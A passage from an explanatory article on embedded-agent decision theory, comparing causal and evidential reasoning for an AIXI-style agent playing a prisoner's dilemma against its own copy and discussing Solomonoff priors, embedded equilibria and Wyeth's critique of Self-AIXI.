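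The difference shows when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Suppose the agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent that counts only the effects its action causes will defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. This is causal decision theory, and standard AIXI reasons the same way. An agent that predicts itself treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. This is evidential decision theory, which chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that the agent takes it. If the agent thinks both will choose the same action with probability $q$, the expected reward is $0.6q$ for cooperating and $1-0.8q$ for defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

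Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs leads to this kind of reasoning. The description of a universe with two copies of an agent needs to include the agent's program only once, plus an instruction to run it twice. If the program is 100 bits long and the instruction takes 10, this description is 90 bits shorter than one with two unrelated programs of that length, so the universe's prior weight is about $10^{27}$ times as large. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, so the agent never regards the two as completely independent.

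A subjective embedded equilibrium is a state in which every agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents take the true similarities into account. The convergence theorem covers only the subjective kind, and only if the grain of truth condition holds, so it doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate. Two copies that both defect in every round can predict this perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if they cooperated, because they never observe it.

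Even perfect beliefs would not settle whether cooperation is rational, because a defender of causal decision theory can accept that the copy will almost certainly make the same choice and still object that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues consider evidential reasoning rational for embedded agents, and give AI systems built from the same base model as a natural example of similar agents. They also see their theory as an idealised model of current systems that use a single network to predict both actions and observations.

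The results also depend on the prior more than the change from environments to universes might suggest. Wyeth points out that, with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture over actions and percepts and the two separate mixtures used by Self-AIXI assign any history probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with either prior can learn whether its actions and surroundings are related. But a constant factor can matter a great deal for an action the agent hardly ever takes, and cooperating with a copy may be such an action.

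Self-prediction helps the robot in the radioactive rooms because it can learn that it tends to misbehave there and decide to stay out. But the same self-doubt kept the swimmer on its island in Wyeth's objection to Self-AIXI. Wyeth sees a trade-off between having an agent plan as if it will carry out its plan and having it allow for outside interference with its choices.

These agents all have unlimited computing power, so they don't address the game with the thermometer, in which thinking itself has a downside. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to solve that problem directly. Another problem arises if an agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its next action. To compare its options, it must still predict the results of actions it is almost sure not to take. The probability of those actions never reaches zero, so the calculation remains defined, but nobody has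 worked out whether its results remain sensible.
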